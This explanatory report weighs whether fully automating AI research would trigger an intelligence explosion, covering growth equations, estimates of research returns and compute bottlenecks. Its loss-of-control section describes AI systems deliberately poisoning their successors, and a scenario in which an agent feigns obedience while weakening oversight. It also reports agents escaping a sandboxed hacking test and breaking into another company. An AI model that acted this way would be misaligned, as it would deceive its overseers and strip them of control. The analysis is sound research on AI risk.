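# The skeptical case that automating AI research is not a uniquely pivotal threshold

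## What the feedback loop is and what is claimed of it

AI research is the work of making better AI systems, and AI systems now do a growing part of it. This creates a feedback loop when each system helps to produce a more capable successor. Many people who worry about losing control of AI expect the decisive moment to come when this loop no longer needs human researchers. They argue that each generation of AI could then build a better one faster than the last, and that people could lose the ability to correct or stop the resulting systems. Skeptics, many of them economists, accept that AI speeds up research but doubt that fully automating it would be uniquely decisive. Research needs chips, time and money as well as thinking, and more thinking does not by itself provide them.

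In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) argue that an intelligence explosion could happen and that governments should prepare for it. They mean an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of progress into months or less. Their co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, and senior figures at OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies trying to automate AI research.

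### The work and the chips

A research project at an AI company begins with an idea, such as a change to a model's design, its training data or the procedure that trains it. Researchers write code to try the idea, run an experiment on a small model, analyze the result, and then drop the idea or test it at a larger scale. The ideas that survive go into a training run, which can take three months or more and produces the model that the company releases. In practice the work is messier. *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, divides it into six categories and over sixty tasks, including small ones like catching a fault during a training run. Epoch rated each task from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where AI does the whole task with little or no human involvement. It admits that the ratings are subjective, but rating tasks separately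 makes it clear that AI can automate some parts of research without automating others. For example, a system might write all the code for an experiment and still choose badly which experiment to run.

All of this needs compute, meaning chips and the calculations they perform. Experimental compute tests ideas, training compute produces the final model, and inference compute runs finished models, including those that work as researchers inside the company. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, and that only 9.6 percent of it went to the final runs behind released models. Their estimates for two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, are 22.6 and 12.3 percent. The rest went to trial runs, synthetic data, unreleased models and other research. These are shares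 of spending, and experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so the shares of actual calculation may differ. Three companies are also a small sample. Still, if millions of AI researchers worked with a fixed stock of chips, they would have to share those chips with their own experiments.

Much of what AI research produces is greater algorithmic efficiency, which means that reaching a given level of capability takes less training compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that better algorithms cut the training compute needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. A company can use such gains to train a stronger model on the chips it already has.

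### Good's claim and the steps inside it

The idea is much older than the systems it now describes. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, reports that Alan Turing suggested in 1951 that thinking machines would soon outstrip people, and that the British mathematician I. J. Good described in 1959 a machine that people could assign to design a better one. Good (1966), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, gave the classic version. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines, and an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow and leave human intelligence far behind. Good wanted the machine built because he thought human survival depended on it, provided the machine was docile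 enough to tell people how to keep it under control. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, adds that each better machine must in turn design a better one, a step that Good left implicit.

Tom Cunningham and colleagues object to the word "unquestionably". Good goes directly from a machine that can do research to an explosion, but they argue that several separate conditions must hold before one leads to the other. These conditions are easy to miss because the usual terms are ambiguous. Cunningham and his co-author Parker Whitfill, who both work at METR, an organization that measures what AI systems can do, report that "recursive self-improvement" has at least three meanings. Some people use it for any feedback from models to better models, some only for feedback strong enough to produce faster-than-exponential growth, and some only for research that runs without people.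 It is safer to distinguish four things: AI that helps with research, full automation of research, self-sustaining acceleration, and an intelligence explosion.

AI already helps with research, and technologies have often helped people develop better versions of them. Better computer chips, for instance, power the tools that engineers use to design the next chips. This does not guarantee full automation, where AI systems could do every research task at least as well as people and at no higher cost. AI systems might continue to lack an ability the work requires, such as the judgment researchers call taste. Even if full automation became possible, regulation or slow adoption could keep companies from using it.

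Even full automation of AI research would not guarantee self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI progress keeps speeding up with no growth in outside inputs such as people or chips. If each improvement is harder to find than the last, a growing workforce of automated researchers may only just keep pace with the difficulty, or may fall behind it. Good's inference fails here because he assumed that a better designer was enough and did not account for how fast the design problem gets harder.

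Self-sustaining acceleration can begin and then stop short of an explosion. Cunningham and colleagues call such an episode a growth spurt. In one of their examples, a model depends on two necessary processes, and AI helps to improve only one of them. If each process initially uses 50 units of compute, then a hundredfold reduction in one lowers the total from 100 to 50.5. This is less than a twofold gain, and further work on the improved process achieves almost nothing. An acceleration may also be too mild to compress years of progress into months. Chan and colleagues therefore treat self-sustaining acceleration as necessary but not sufficient for a software-driven explosion.

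Cunningham and colleagues reserve the word "explosion" for capabilities that go to infinity in finite time, a much stricter sense than Chan and colleagues use. In this report, "explosion" means years of progress in months unless otherwise noted.

### The growth equation

To work out when full automation would lead to acceleration, writers on both sides borrow an equation from the economics of growth, where Charles Jones introduced it in 1995 to describe how research adds to the stock of ideas. In the version that Chan and colleagues use, it is

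dA/dt = A^(1 − β) × E^λ

Here A stands for algorithmic efficiency, dA/dt for the rate at which it improves, and E for research effort. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much more a larger workforce achieves. Doubling the effort doubles the rate of improvement if λ is 1, but raises it by only about 41 percent if λ is 0.5, because researchers duplicate each other's work and spend time on coordination. Ord follows economists in calling this the stepping-on-toes effect. The exponent β (beta) measures the fishing-out effect, the tendency of ideas to get harder to find as the easy ones are used up. If effort stays constant and β is 1, every doubling of A halves the percentage rate at which A grows. Keeping that rate steady therefore takes more and more researchers.

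Dividing λ by β gives the returns to research effort, r, which is the number of times algorithmic efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. When the researchers are human, r determines only how fast their number must grow to sustain a given pace of progress. Under full automation r matters more, because efficiency then determines the number of researchers. If models need half as much compute to run, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so E grows in proportion to A. (If models instead need less compute to train, the gain comes as a more capable model. Chan and colleagues assume that effort still grows in proportion, an assumption they call potentially questionable.) Substituting a multiple of A for E makes the percentage growth rate of A proportional to A^(λ − β). That rate rises with A when λ is greater than β, or equivalently when r is above 1. Each doubling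 of efficiency then doubles the workforce, which produces more than one further doubling of efficiency.

Two cases with invented values show how much the pace of progress depends on r, even when AI systems do all of the research. If λ is 0.8 and β is 0.5, r is 1.6 and each doubling of A takes about 81 percent as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes a year, the second takes less than ten months and the third less than eight, and under the equation an unlimited number of doublings occur in a little over five years. If the two values are swapped, r is about 0.63 and each doubling takes about 23 percent longer than the one before, so progress never ends but keeps slowing down.

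Nobody need believe in the unlimited doublings. Chan and colleagues note that r must eventually fall below 1 as progress meets physical limits, and Ord doubts that anyone in the field takes the infinity literally. Ord also shows that it owes something to the form of the equation. If dA/dt were equal to A × log(A), growth would outrun every exponential and still never reach infinity at a finite date. (Ord writes r for something else, the exponent 1 + λ − β. That number also crosses 1 exactly when λ overtakes β, but otherwise the two are not interchangeable.)

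A more serious reservation is that the equation has no term for experimental compute or data, which Chan and colleagues leave out for simplicity. The central estimates of r they cite are above 1, with wide margins of error, but even a value known to be above 1 would imply acceleration only if nothing else runs short.

### How strong a loop is

Cunningham and colleagues account for the missing inputs with a more general tool, the elasticity. An elasticity is the percentage change in an output caused by a one percent change in one input, while the other inputs stay the same. If one percent more research effort raises the rate of improvement by 0.8 percent, the elasticity is 0.8. A feedback loop is a chain of these links between inputs and outputs, and its strength is the product of their elasticities.

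Their basic model has two loops. In the first, algorithmic efficiency directly affects the search for further improvements, usually by making them harder to find. In the second, which they call the core feedback loop, efficiency raises AI capabilities, which in turn help to find improvements. Progress in efficiency sustains its own acceleration when the strengths of the two loops add up to more than 1. For example, if the direct link has an elasticity of 0.5, one percent more efficiency yields 0.5 percent more capability, and one percent more capability yields 0.8 percent faster improvement, then the core loop has a strength of 0.4 (0.5 × 0.8). The sum is 0.9, and progress fades. Raising the effect of capability on improvement from 0.8 to 1.2 brings the sum to 1.1, which is enough for acceleration. The condition on r is a special case in which the direct link is 1 − β and the loop through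 the automated workforce has strength λ, so the sum exceeds 1 when λ exceeds β.

Because the strengths multiply, one weak link can disable a loop whose other links are all strong. Elasticities also change. If AI researchers become abundant but experimental compute does not, extra capability may add less and less to the rate of improvement, weakening the loop as it runs. Much of the dispute between the two camps is about which links will weaken, and how soon. A rough calibration by Cunningham and colleagues puts the loop below the threshold at present, though probably strengthening.

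### What "uniquely pivotal" means

Calling the full automation of AI research a uniquely pivotal threshold means claiming that progress speeds up sharply at that point, that research alone is enough to speed it up, and that people lose control there and not somewhere else. Any one of these claims can be false while the others are true.

A sharp change at the threshold is doubtful even on some accounts of how an explosion would happen. The Epoch AI researchers who compiled the task list say an explosion could start well before full automation, because AI would already be helping researchers substantially. Automating the last few tasks might then cause no visible break in the trend. If r is below 1, crossing the threshold would not set off any lasting acceleration.

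Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that the research loop alone could plausibly make software progress faster and faster, even if the stock of hardware stopped growing at the moment of full automation. Chan and colleagues explain that software has an advantage over hardware because a company can use an improved model almost at once, but has to wait for factories to supply better chips. There are also economic loops, in which more capable AI earns revenue and raises economic output, which pay for more chips and data, which make AI more capable again. When Cunningham and colleagues add these loops to their model, the total feedback can exceed 1, the threshold for accelerating progress, although the research loop on its own does not. In that case, the usefulness of AI to the rest of the economy would matter as much as its skill at research.

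The growth equation has no term for human oversight, so the claim about control needs different evidence. Chan and colleagues argue that people who no longer take part in the research lose both the opportunity and the expertise to find faults, and that a system with aims of its own could corrupt the systems it helps to build. Ord adds that larger jumps between releases would deprive society of the chance to learn from the harm that moderately capable systems do. These reasons to think that automated research is dangerous apply to some degree at any speed, but they do not show that it is the only dangerous stage of AI development. In the summer of 2026, before anyone had fully automated AI research, roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents were supposed to work in isolation on a test of hacking skill, but they had coordinated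 with each other and gained unauthorized internet access.

### Who the skeptics are

The skeptics do not all reject the same claim. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who worked at Epoch AI before founding Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work, find an intelligence explosion implausible. They still expect the economy to double every year or two, according to the description of their podcast interview, *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*. They dispute that research is the route to such change. The economists around Cunningham make the more guarded claim that automation does not necessarily lead to acceleration. Cunningham and Whitfill write in their note for METR that they cannot rule out an acceleration that is both rapid and long.

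Epoch AI has no single position. Many of its best-known arguments appeared in its newsletter, *Gradient Updates*, whose authors hold differing views. According to the newsletter's notice, posts reflect their authors' views and Epoch does not necessarily endorse them. One Epoch post, quoted by Tom Davidson of Forethought in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, argues that if experiments and insight cannot easily replace each other, a software-driven acceleration would last only until compute ran short. The same post concedes that there is no good estimate of how far they can replace each other. In another Epoch post, *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) think the data on both sides are shakier than most people realize.

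The camps also don't divide neatly by profession or employer. Anton Korinek, a growth economist, co-wrote the warning by Chan and colleagues. Whitfill worked with Cunningham on the skeptical paper, but he and Ho also produced the estimates of r that the warning relies on.

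## The case that automated AI research is the decisive threshold

Current defenders of a version of Good's claim estimate how many automated researchers a company could run, and whether that workforce would improve AI software faster than further improvements get harder to find. The fullest statements of this view come from Chan and colleagues; Forethought, a research organization that studies the arrival of very advanced AI; and the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025).

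### Why software comes first

AI could also speed up the design and production of chips. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three types of intelligence explosion*, distinguish a feedback loop that improves only software from loops that improve chip technology or the whole chain of chip production. They think the hardware loops, which have to wait for factories, could also become very fast but might start more gradually. They also think an intelligence explosion driven by software alone would probably concentrate power in one company or country, while one driven by the whole chain would spread it across many.

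Companies may also automate AI research before most other work. Chan and colleagues point out that the work happens on computers and that many of its results are easy to score. A company that automates it gains a large advantage over its rivals, and no one has better data on how its researchers work. Anthropic wrote in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that a system able to design and develop its own successor did not yet exist and was not inevitable, but could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder and one of Chan's co-authors, was more definite in Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026), saying that AI progress was going to speed up. Anthropic sells AI, so it has a financial interest in these forecasts, but it also has data that outsiders lack.

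### Twenty million researchers

How large a workforce could one company run? Language models produce text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough inference compute to generate about 10^13 tokens a day. They then need the number of tokens in a day of research. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens on average in runs of up to eight hours, the length of a working day. Dividing the first number by the second gives

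10^13 / (5 × 10^5) = 2 × 10^7

or about 20 million researchers. Allowing the tokens in a researcher-day to be ten times fewer or ten times more gives a range from 2 million to 200 million. The leading companies now employ thousands.

The estimate is weakest where it converts a day's worth of tokens into a day's worth of expert research. Chan and colleagues assume that an expert-level system would need about as much compute to run as today's systems do, but the first such systems may need far more. Forethought considers a case in which a system must think for thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought. Ten million copies would then do the work of only a few thousand people. The estimate also assumes that all of OpenAI's inference compute goes to research, leaving none for its customers.

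Such a shortfall might not last long. Chan and colleagues cite a finding that the price of running a model at a fixed level of performance has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level, although cheaper chips account for part of the fall. They expect that even the current pace of efficiency gains would expand a fully automated workforce a hundredfold within months or years, whereas the number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much.

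They argue that so many researchers would matter because AI progress would probably slow dramatically if today's field had a tenth as many researchers, or if they worked a tenth as fast. That is plausible, but it doesn't establish that ten times more researchers would speed progress up by as much. A restaurant with ten cooks would struggle if it lost nine of them, but hiring ninety more wouldn't increase its output tenfold if it still had the same number of stoves.

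### Seventeen months to a tenfold pace

The workforce estimate gives the size of the research effort at one moment. To test whether progress would keep accelerating, Chan and colleagues return to the growth equation, with λ at 1.40 and β at 1.01. Because λ exceeds β by 0.39, each doubling of algorithmic efficiency multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, so the next doubling takes about 76 percent as long. They set the first doubling at 4.5 months, a recent estimate of how long software improvements now take to double training efficiency.

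A tenfold pace requires log₂(10)/0.39, or about 8.5 doublings. They round this up to nine and add the durations together:

4.5 × (1 − 0.76^9) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

At that point, a year of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks. The first 17 months would contain nine doublings, which would take about 40 months at the starting pace. Most of the speedup would come late, with the ninth doubling taking about two weeks.

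This calculation is cautious in one respect, because it starts at today's pace, as if adding 20 million researchers made no immediate difference. But including them in the equation gives an absurd result. If they replaced 5,000 people and λ were 1.40, research would become about 110,000 times faster, and the first doubling would take less than two minutes. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that economists have checked such equations only against growth of a few percent a year, and that researchers must solve some problems in sequence. Forethought guesses that the initial jump would be much smaller, and that efficiency, which now doubles about every six months, might double every month or two.

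The estimate of 1.40 for λ is also suspicious. It implies that doubling the number of researchers makes progress about 2.6 times faster, although duplicated work should make it less than twice as fast. Ho and Whitfill, who estimated the values behind these averages, regard a λ above 1 as unrealistic, but they hope that r, the ratio of λ to β, is still informative even when the separate values are not. Progress accelerates if r exceeds 1, at a rate that depends on the difference between λ and β. If both values were half as large, r would still be about 1.39, but each doubling would take 87 percent as long as the one before, and the tenfold pace would arrive after about 32 months. The figure of 17 months is therefore less secure than the claim that r exceeds 1.

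### Where the estimates of r come from

Ho and Whitfill estimated r from the history of computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and language models. For each field, they compared growth in algorithmic efficiency with growth in research effort, which they measured by the number of published papers. Chan and colleagues describe the measure as the number of unique authors. If efficiency doubled more often than effort did, r was above 1. They had only an average growth rate for efficiency in each field rather than yearly figures, so Ho and Whitfill began with broad assumptions about the parameters and used the data to narrow them.

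Their central estimates run from 1.2 to 1.9, with the highest for language models. The 90 percent interval for language models, 1.07 to 3.21, is entirely above 1, but the intervals for the other two fields extend down to 0.73 and 0.38. The evidence favors acceleration, but in those two fields it is also compatible with a feedback loop that fades.

Counting papers misses ideas that come from other fields. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, commonly uses a technique called residual connections that owes much to computer vision. Ho and Whitfill therefore also measured research effort by OpenAI's spending on compute and its staff numbers after late 2022. Compute spending grew about 3.7-fold a year and staff about 2.3-fold. They give compute two-thirds of the weight, which means total effort doubled about 1.66 times a year. Efficiency doubled about 1.59 times a year, so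 r is roughly 0.96, just below the threshold. This measure leaves out the academic research that OpenAI drew on. If academic effort grew more slowly than OpenAI's, including it would raise r.

Chan and colleagues name further errors that could make estimates of r too high or too low. Compute grew rapidly throughout the period, so some of the progress credited to researchers may have come from the added compute. The transformer, for instance, brings large gains at high training compute and small ones at low compute. In the other direction, most estimates leave out what companies gain by refining a model after its main training run or by giving it better tools. The estimates also measure training efficiency, but the number of AI researchers a company can run depends more directly on how efficiently it can run them, and nobody knows whether r is similar for the two.

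Forethought adjusted for these omissions by judgment. It began with estimates from several fields, including 1.4 for image recognition, and allowed for up to a twofold increase for gains outside the main training algorithms and perhaps another twofold for new capabilities. This gave a range of about 1 to 4, which it lowered to between 0.5 and 2 because the chips in its scenario are fixed. The threshold lies well inside the lowered range. In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Tom Davidson puts the chance of a software-only explosion, on a demanding definition, at 10 to 40 percent.

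Forethought's case doesn't depend entirely on r being above 1. Suppose r is 0.7 and the first doubling takes a month. The next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Progress slows from the start, but AI software still becomes about 30 times better in under a year. Forethought very roughly compares this with a year of current progress from software, chips and spending combined. The gain would come when AI systems could already do all of AI research. Forethought also sees no reason why progress should stop near the human level, since humans are probably just the first species intelligent enough to do science.

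### Judgment in place of numbers

The quality of researchers may matter more than their number. A very large number of mediocre scientists might never do the work of one exceptional scientist. The AI Futures Project therefore puts most of the weight on research taste, the ability to choose promising directions, select experiments and learn from the results. Two of its members surveyed eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that progress would be six times faster if every researcher were as good as the best employee instead of the typical one.

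Its model has three stages. In the first, an "automated coder" replaces a company's entire coding staff. In the second, AI systems acquire the taste of the best human researcher, and human researchers become obsolete. In the third, the systems improve themselves, and better coding adds progressively less because experiments have to wait for chips. Better taste can still help, since it gets more out of each experiment. If taste improves faster than ideas get harder to find, each doubling takes less time than the last, even without more compute. The group calls this a "taste-only singularity".

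This is the most direct answer to the objection that chips limit research, but taste is much harder to measure than efficiency. The group admits that many of the model's other values are also intuitive guesses, and its simulations range from superintelligence within months of full automation to a feedback loop that fades until more compute arrives. In December 2025 Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, put the chance of going from an automated coder to superintelligence in under a year at 30 percent, and in under three years at 60 percent. The model had given 26 and 43 percent with his settings, and he raised the figures partly because it leaves out the automation of chip research and of the wider economy. His forecast also starts before research is fully automated, so it doesn't isolate what happens at that threshold. His colleague Daniel Kokotajlo calls the model the best available but trusts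 it less on how fast an intelligence explosion would be than on when coding will be automated.

### From speed to loss of control

Faster research alone doesn't take control away from anyone, but it would come as people left the work and lost the expertise to find faults. Companies could use AI systems to check other AI systems, but according to Chan and colleagues, no one yet knows how to do this reliably, and recent generations of these systems have become harder to oversee.

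Acceleration also leaves less time for each check. Suppose a company needs two months to examine a model for hidden faults. At the start of the 17-month calculation, efficiency would complete less than half a doubling during the examination. By the ninth doubling, it would double four or more times in those two months, and the company would be examining a model that its researchers, by then all AI systems, had long since replaced. Forethought stresses that ordinary improvements feeding back into research would be enough to produce this acceleration, without a sudden leap.

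The greatest concern is that a flawed system would help to make the next one. An AI researcher that writes training data, or the tests a new model has to pass, could accidentally pass its faults on to its successor. Forethought and Chan and colleagues both use the term "poisoning" for cases where a system does this deliberately. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025 by Kokotajlo, Lifland and others, describes in detail how this could happen. In it, AI systems come to make up most of a fictional company, under a shrinking group of sidelined human managers. One of these systems, Agent-4, appears obedient while it weakens the company's oversight and prepares to shape its successor, Agent-5. A scenario like this can show that such steps fit together, but it can't establish how likely they are.

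Chan and colleagues do not claim that an explosion must end this way. AI systems could surpass people in narrow fields such as mathematics long before they surpass them in most others, which would give society more time to respond. They could also speed up safety research. Whether that help would arrive in time depends on how well people could check it, and the same loss of expertise would make checking harder.

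### What its defenders concede

Chan and colleagues list four frictions that could slow or stop the loop. They have a direct estimate for only one of them, diminishing returns, and that estimate, r, is uncertain. Another friction is that some tasks may resist automation. They cite a theoretical result that sufficiently fast automation of software and hardware research could overcome this, but they have no data on which tasks will resist or how much they would slow the rest.

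Some processes, above all training runs, also take time no matter how many researchers there are. A company could keep improving an existing model instead of training a new one, or it could shorten the runs. In an example from Forethought, a company uses a 30-fold gain in training efficiency to finish a run in a third of the time and spends the remaining tenfold gain on a larger model. Forethought concludes that training time would probably delay an explosion, not prevent it. Chan and colleagues are less sure how much such methods can help.

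The remaining constraint is the supply of data and compute. Text on the internet is growing too slowly to support even the current pace of progress beyond 2028, and people may have little to demonstrate to systems that outperform them. Companies have partly overcome this limit in mathematics and coding by letting models attempt problems and learn from whether they succeed. This method suits AI research because a system can try a change and observe the result. In biology, testing an idea may require a slow and expensive laboratory experiment, so an AI system could become much better at improving AI without improving nearly as fast at everything else.

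Chan and colleagues call the evidence on compute mixed. In their view, the limited data suggest a software-only explosion is impossible if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs, but they do not know whether experiments must grow that way.

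## The argument that compute for experiments sets the pace

Researchers have to run an experiment to learn whether a change to a model will work, and experiments take compute. If a company gained a million AI researchers overnight but no new chips, it would have far more ideas and almost no extra capacity to test them. It could waste fewer runs by choosing its experiments more carefully, but after that, more researchers would add little, and the remaining ideas would keep getting harder to find.

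Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett make this argument in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, the post Davidson set out to answer. Earlier work at Epoch had found that a software-only explosion, in the strict sense of growth without limit, was about as likely as not if research effort were the only input. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* had already called that condition a critical assumption. Erdil and Barnett think it is probably false. They argue that research needs both thinking and experimental data, and that neither can fully replace the other. Once compute ran short, progress would require more chips, and AI could speed up their production only if companies used it throughout the semiconductor industry and probably among its suppliers too.

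Their evidence is thin, as they admit. Among software fields, AI has had both the fastest growth in experimental compute and the fastest software progress, each about three- to fourfold a year. This suggests that experiments matter, although both might grow anyway in a well-funded field. They also note that software libraries and AI coding tools took over much of the programming in research without any dramatic acceleration. That comparison is now dated. The post had appeared by April 2025, when Davidson was responding to it, and Chan and colleagues report that the AI-written share of approved code at Anthropic rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80 percent in May 2026.

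### The ceiling

To make the argument precise, Davidson uses a standard formula from economics, the constant-elasticity-of-substitution function, in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*:

Y = [0.5 × K^ρ + 0.5 × L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here Y is the pace of software progress, K is compute for experiments and L is research labor, each measured as a multiple of today's level. The two 0.5s give compute and labor equal weight. The parameter ρ (rho) determines how easily one can replace the other, and the elasticity of substitution is 1/(1 − ρ). When ρ is 0, the elasticity is 1 and the formula reduces to the square root of K × L, so more labor always helps. When ρ is negative, the elasticity is below 1 and the two inputs are complements.

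Suppose K stays at 1 while L grows without limit. If ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks towards zero, which leaves

Y = 0.5^(1/ρ)

If ρ is −0.2, progress could never go faster than 2^5, or 32, times today's pace, however many researchers the company added. If ρ is −0.4, the limit is 2^2.5, or about 5.7, times today's pace. The table gives the pace for various amounts of labor, with compute fixed.

| ρ | Elasticity of substitution | 10 times the labor | 1,000 times the labor | 1 million times the labor | Ceiling |
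|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3.2 | 32 | 1,000 | none |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 3.0 | 18 | 109 | 1,024 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| −1 | 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |

Davidson thinks ρ most likely lies between −0.2 and 0, and that the exact value within this range makes little difference until labor has grown by several factors of ten. That is true of a tenfold increase. But with a thousandfold increase, the pace is 10 times today's if ρ is −0.2 and 32 times today's if ρ is 0, and a first automated workforce of 20 million would already be more than a thousand times the size of today's staff.

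He also treats the equal weights as minor, but they have a large effect on the ceiling, which equals the weight on compute raised to the power 1/ρ. Ho and Whitfill base their two-thirds weight for compute on its share of research spending, which in a competitive market should equal the weight, at least near the present mix of inputs. Raising the weight from one-half to two-thirds lowers the ceiling from 32 to 7.6 when ρ is −0.2, and from 5.7 to 2.8 when ρ is −0.4.

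### A number from manufacturing

Erdil and Barnett lack a good estimate for AI research, so they look to the rest of the economy, where complements are common. They cite Oberfield and Raval's 2014 estimate of 0.7 for the elasticity of substitution between labor and capital in American manufacturing. That makes ρ about −0.43, which Davidson rounds to −0.4, and the ceiling about 5. As Davidson understands it, economists' estimates of ρ range from −1.2 to −0.15, which would put the ceiling anywhere from about 2 to 100.

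The analogy with manufacturing is weak. Davidson notes that such estimates typically come from data in which the ratio of labor to capital varies only about twofold, whereas automation could multiply research labor by thousands. The data reflect the effect of adding workers, not of making them smarter or faster. An AI researcher may also learn a good deal from a tiny model, while a manufacturer can't learn much by building a washing machine at a thousandth of its normal size. The analogy is still a reason not to assume that labor can replace compute without limit, but the figure of 0.7 deserves little weight. Erdil and Barnett accept that an elasticity of 1 or more is possible, though they still think a software-only explosion is unlikely.

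Davidson adds that estimates over longer periods tend to show easier substitution. The growth economist Charles Jones has suggested that when a workforce suddenly grows, the new workers have to share the old equipment, but over time firms invent methods that suit the new mix of labor and equipment, and ρ moves towards 0. Davidson thinks fast AI researchers might reorganize their work in days or weeks instead of decades. That is possible, but they would have to test new ways of doing research on the same chips they use for their other experiments. The economies in the long-run estimates were also accumulating capital while they adapted.

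Ho and Whitfill's numbers imply that progress would not accelerate even if ρ were 0. Compute would not put a ceiling on progress, but automation would multiply only the labor input, which has a third of the weight, so the effective returns to research effort would be a third of r. Their central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 would fall to between 0.4 and 0.6, well below the threshold of 1 for acceleration. Dividing Forethought's range of 1 to 4 by three would also put most of it below 1, although Davidson calls the returns "comfortably good enough" when ρ is 0.

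### A fast burst under a low ceiling

Progress could speed up greatly even with a ceiling on its pace. At 32 times today's pace, a year's worth of software progress would take eleven days, and at 5.7 times, about nine weeks. The ceiling also doesn't determine how soon progress could reach a high speed or how long it could stay there.

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* begins with AI that can replace each human researcher at a company with 30 equally capable systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. A worked example can treat this as 900 times the labor and assume that compute for experiments stays fixed and that efficiency doubles every six months at today's pace. For the growth equation, the example uses invented values of 1 for λ and 0.7 for β, which make r about 1.4.

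If ρ is −0.4, the pace jumps to 4.8 times today's. More labor then adds almost nothing, while ideas keep getting harder to find, so the pace falls to 3.1 times today's after one doubling of efficiency, 2.0 after two and 1.2 after three. It drops below today's before the fourth doubling is complete. The first three doublings take about eight months, compared with eighteen at today's pace. If ρ is −0.2, the pace jumps to about 10 times today's and stays above today's for roughly six doublings. The first four take a little over five months, compared with two years at today's pace.

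Neither case involves self-sustaining acceleration, because the pace falls from the first day. Yet in the second, two years of software progress happen in five months. The sudden jump is an artifact of the example, which has AI take over all of the research at once.

The same distinction may explain a claim that puzzled Davidson. Erdil and Barnett write that an elasticity of 0.7 would make a software-only explosion fizzle out before efficiency had improved even tenfold. Davidson could not find the source of this claim and reconstructed it as a ceiling of about 6 on the pace of improvement, but the claim is about the total improvement. In the worked case with ρ at −0.4, efficiency rises about elevenfold before progress becomes slower than it is today, which is not far from their figure.

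Forethought's own simulation, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, holds experimental compute constant. It assumes that software has supplied half of recent AI progress and growing compute the other half, so three years of overall progress in one year would require six years of software progress. If software progress were capped at 5.7 times today's pace, overall progress could reach only about 2.8 times today's pace. The simulation gives about a 60 percent chance of at least three years of progress within one year, and about a 20 percent chance of at least ten years. The chances of the same progress within four months are about 40 and 10 percent. Forethought warns against trusting the exact numbers. It concludes more broadly that progress over a year could easily be more than three times faster and might be more than ten times faster, but would not be thirty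 times faster without a major change of paradigm.

### Cheaper experiments

The ceiling holds only if the amount of experimentation stays fixed, and Davidson argues that it would not. If better algorithms halve the compute a model needs, a company can run twice as many experiments on models of that capability with the same chips. Better algorithms would then increase both inputs to research.

The constant-elasticity function can't settle this by itself, because it describes how inputs combine at a single moment. Whether progress speeds up also depends on how past improvements change the inputs. One way to include this is to put experiments into the growth equation:

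dA/dt = A^(1 − β) × (N^(2/3) × L^(1/3))^λ

N is the number of experiments, L is the number of AI researchers, and the weights come from Ho and Whitfill's two-thirds share for compute. As before, L grows in proportion to efficiency, A. Let N grow in proportion to A^δ, where δ (delta) measures how far better algorithms make experiments cheaper. Progress accelerates when

λ × (1/3 + 2δ/3) > β

If better algorithms don't reduce the compute that experiments need, δ is 0 and r must exceed 3. If δ is 0.5, so that a fourfold gain in efficiency doubles the number of experiments, r must exceed 1.5. If δ is 1, r need only exceed 1. Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of r, which run from 1.2 to 1.9, are below the threshold in the first case, on both sides of it in the second, and above it in the third.

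This version lets labor replace experiments fairly easily. If the two are complements instead, the input that grows more slowly eventually limits the rate of progress. In that case, no value of r can sustain acceleration when δ is 0, as Ho and Whitfill also conclude, and r must exceed 2 when δ is 0.5. When δ is 1, r still has to exceed only 1, because experiments and researchers grow together and neither runs short. Then ρ, which most of the argument has been about, no longer determines whether progress accelerates.

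A skeptic can reply that only large experiments count. In a comment under his post, Davidson defines a near-frontier experiment as one that uses 1 percent of the compute of the largest training run. The number a company can afford is then

N = 100 × total compute / compute for the largest run

Efficiency does not appear in this formula. If the company uses better algorithms to train a more capable model on the same chips, each near-frontier experiment still takes as much compute as before, and δ is 0. The company could instead train models of a fixed capability on fewer and fewer chips. That would free compute for experiments but postpone the more capable model.

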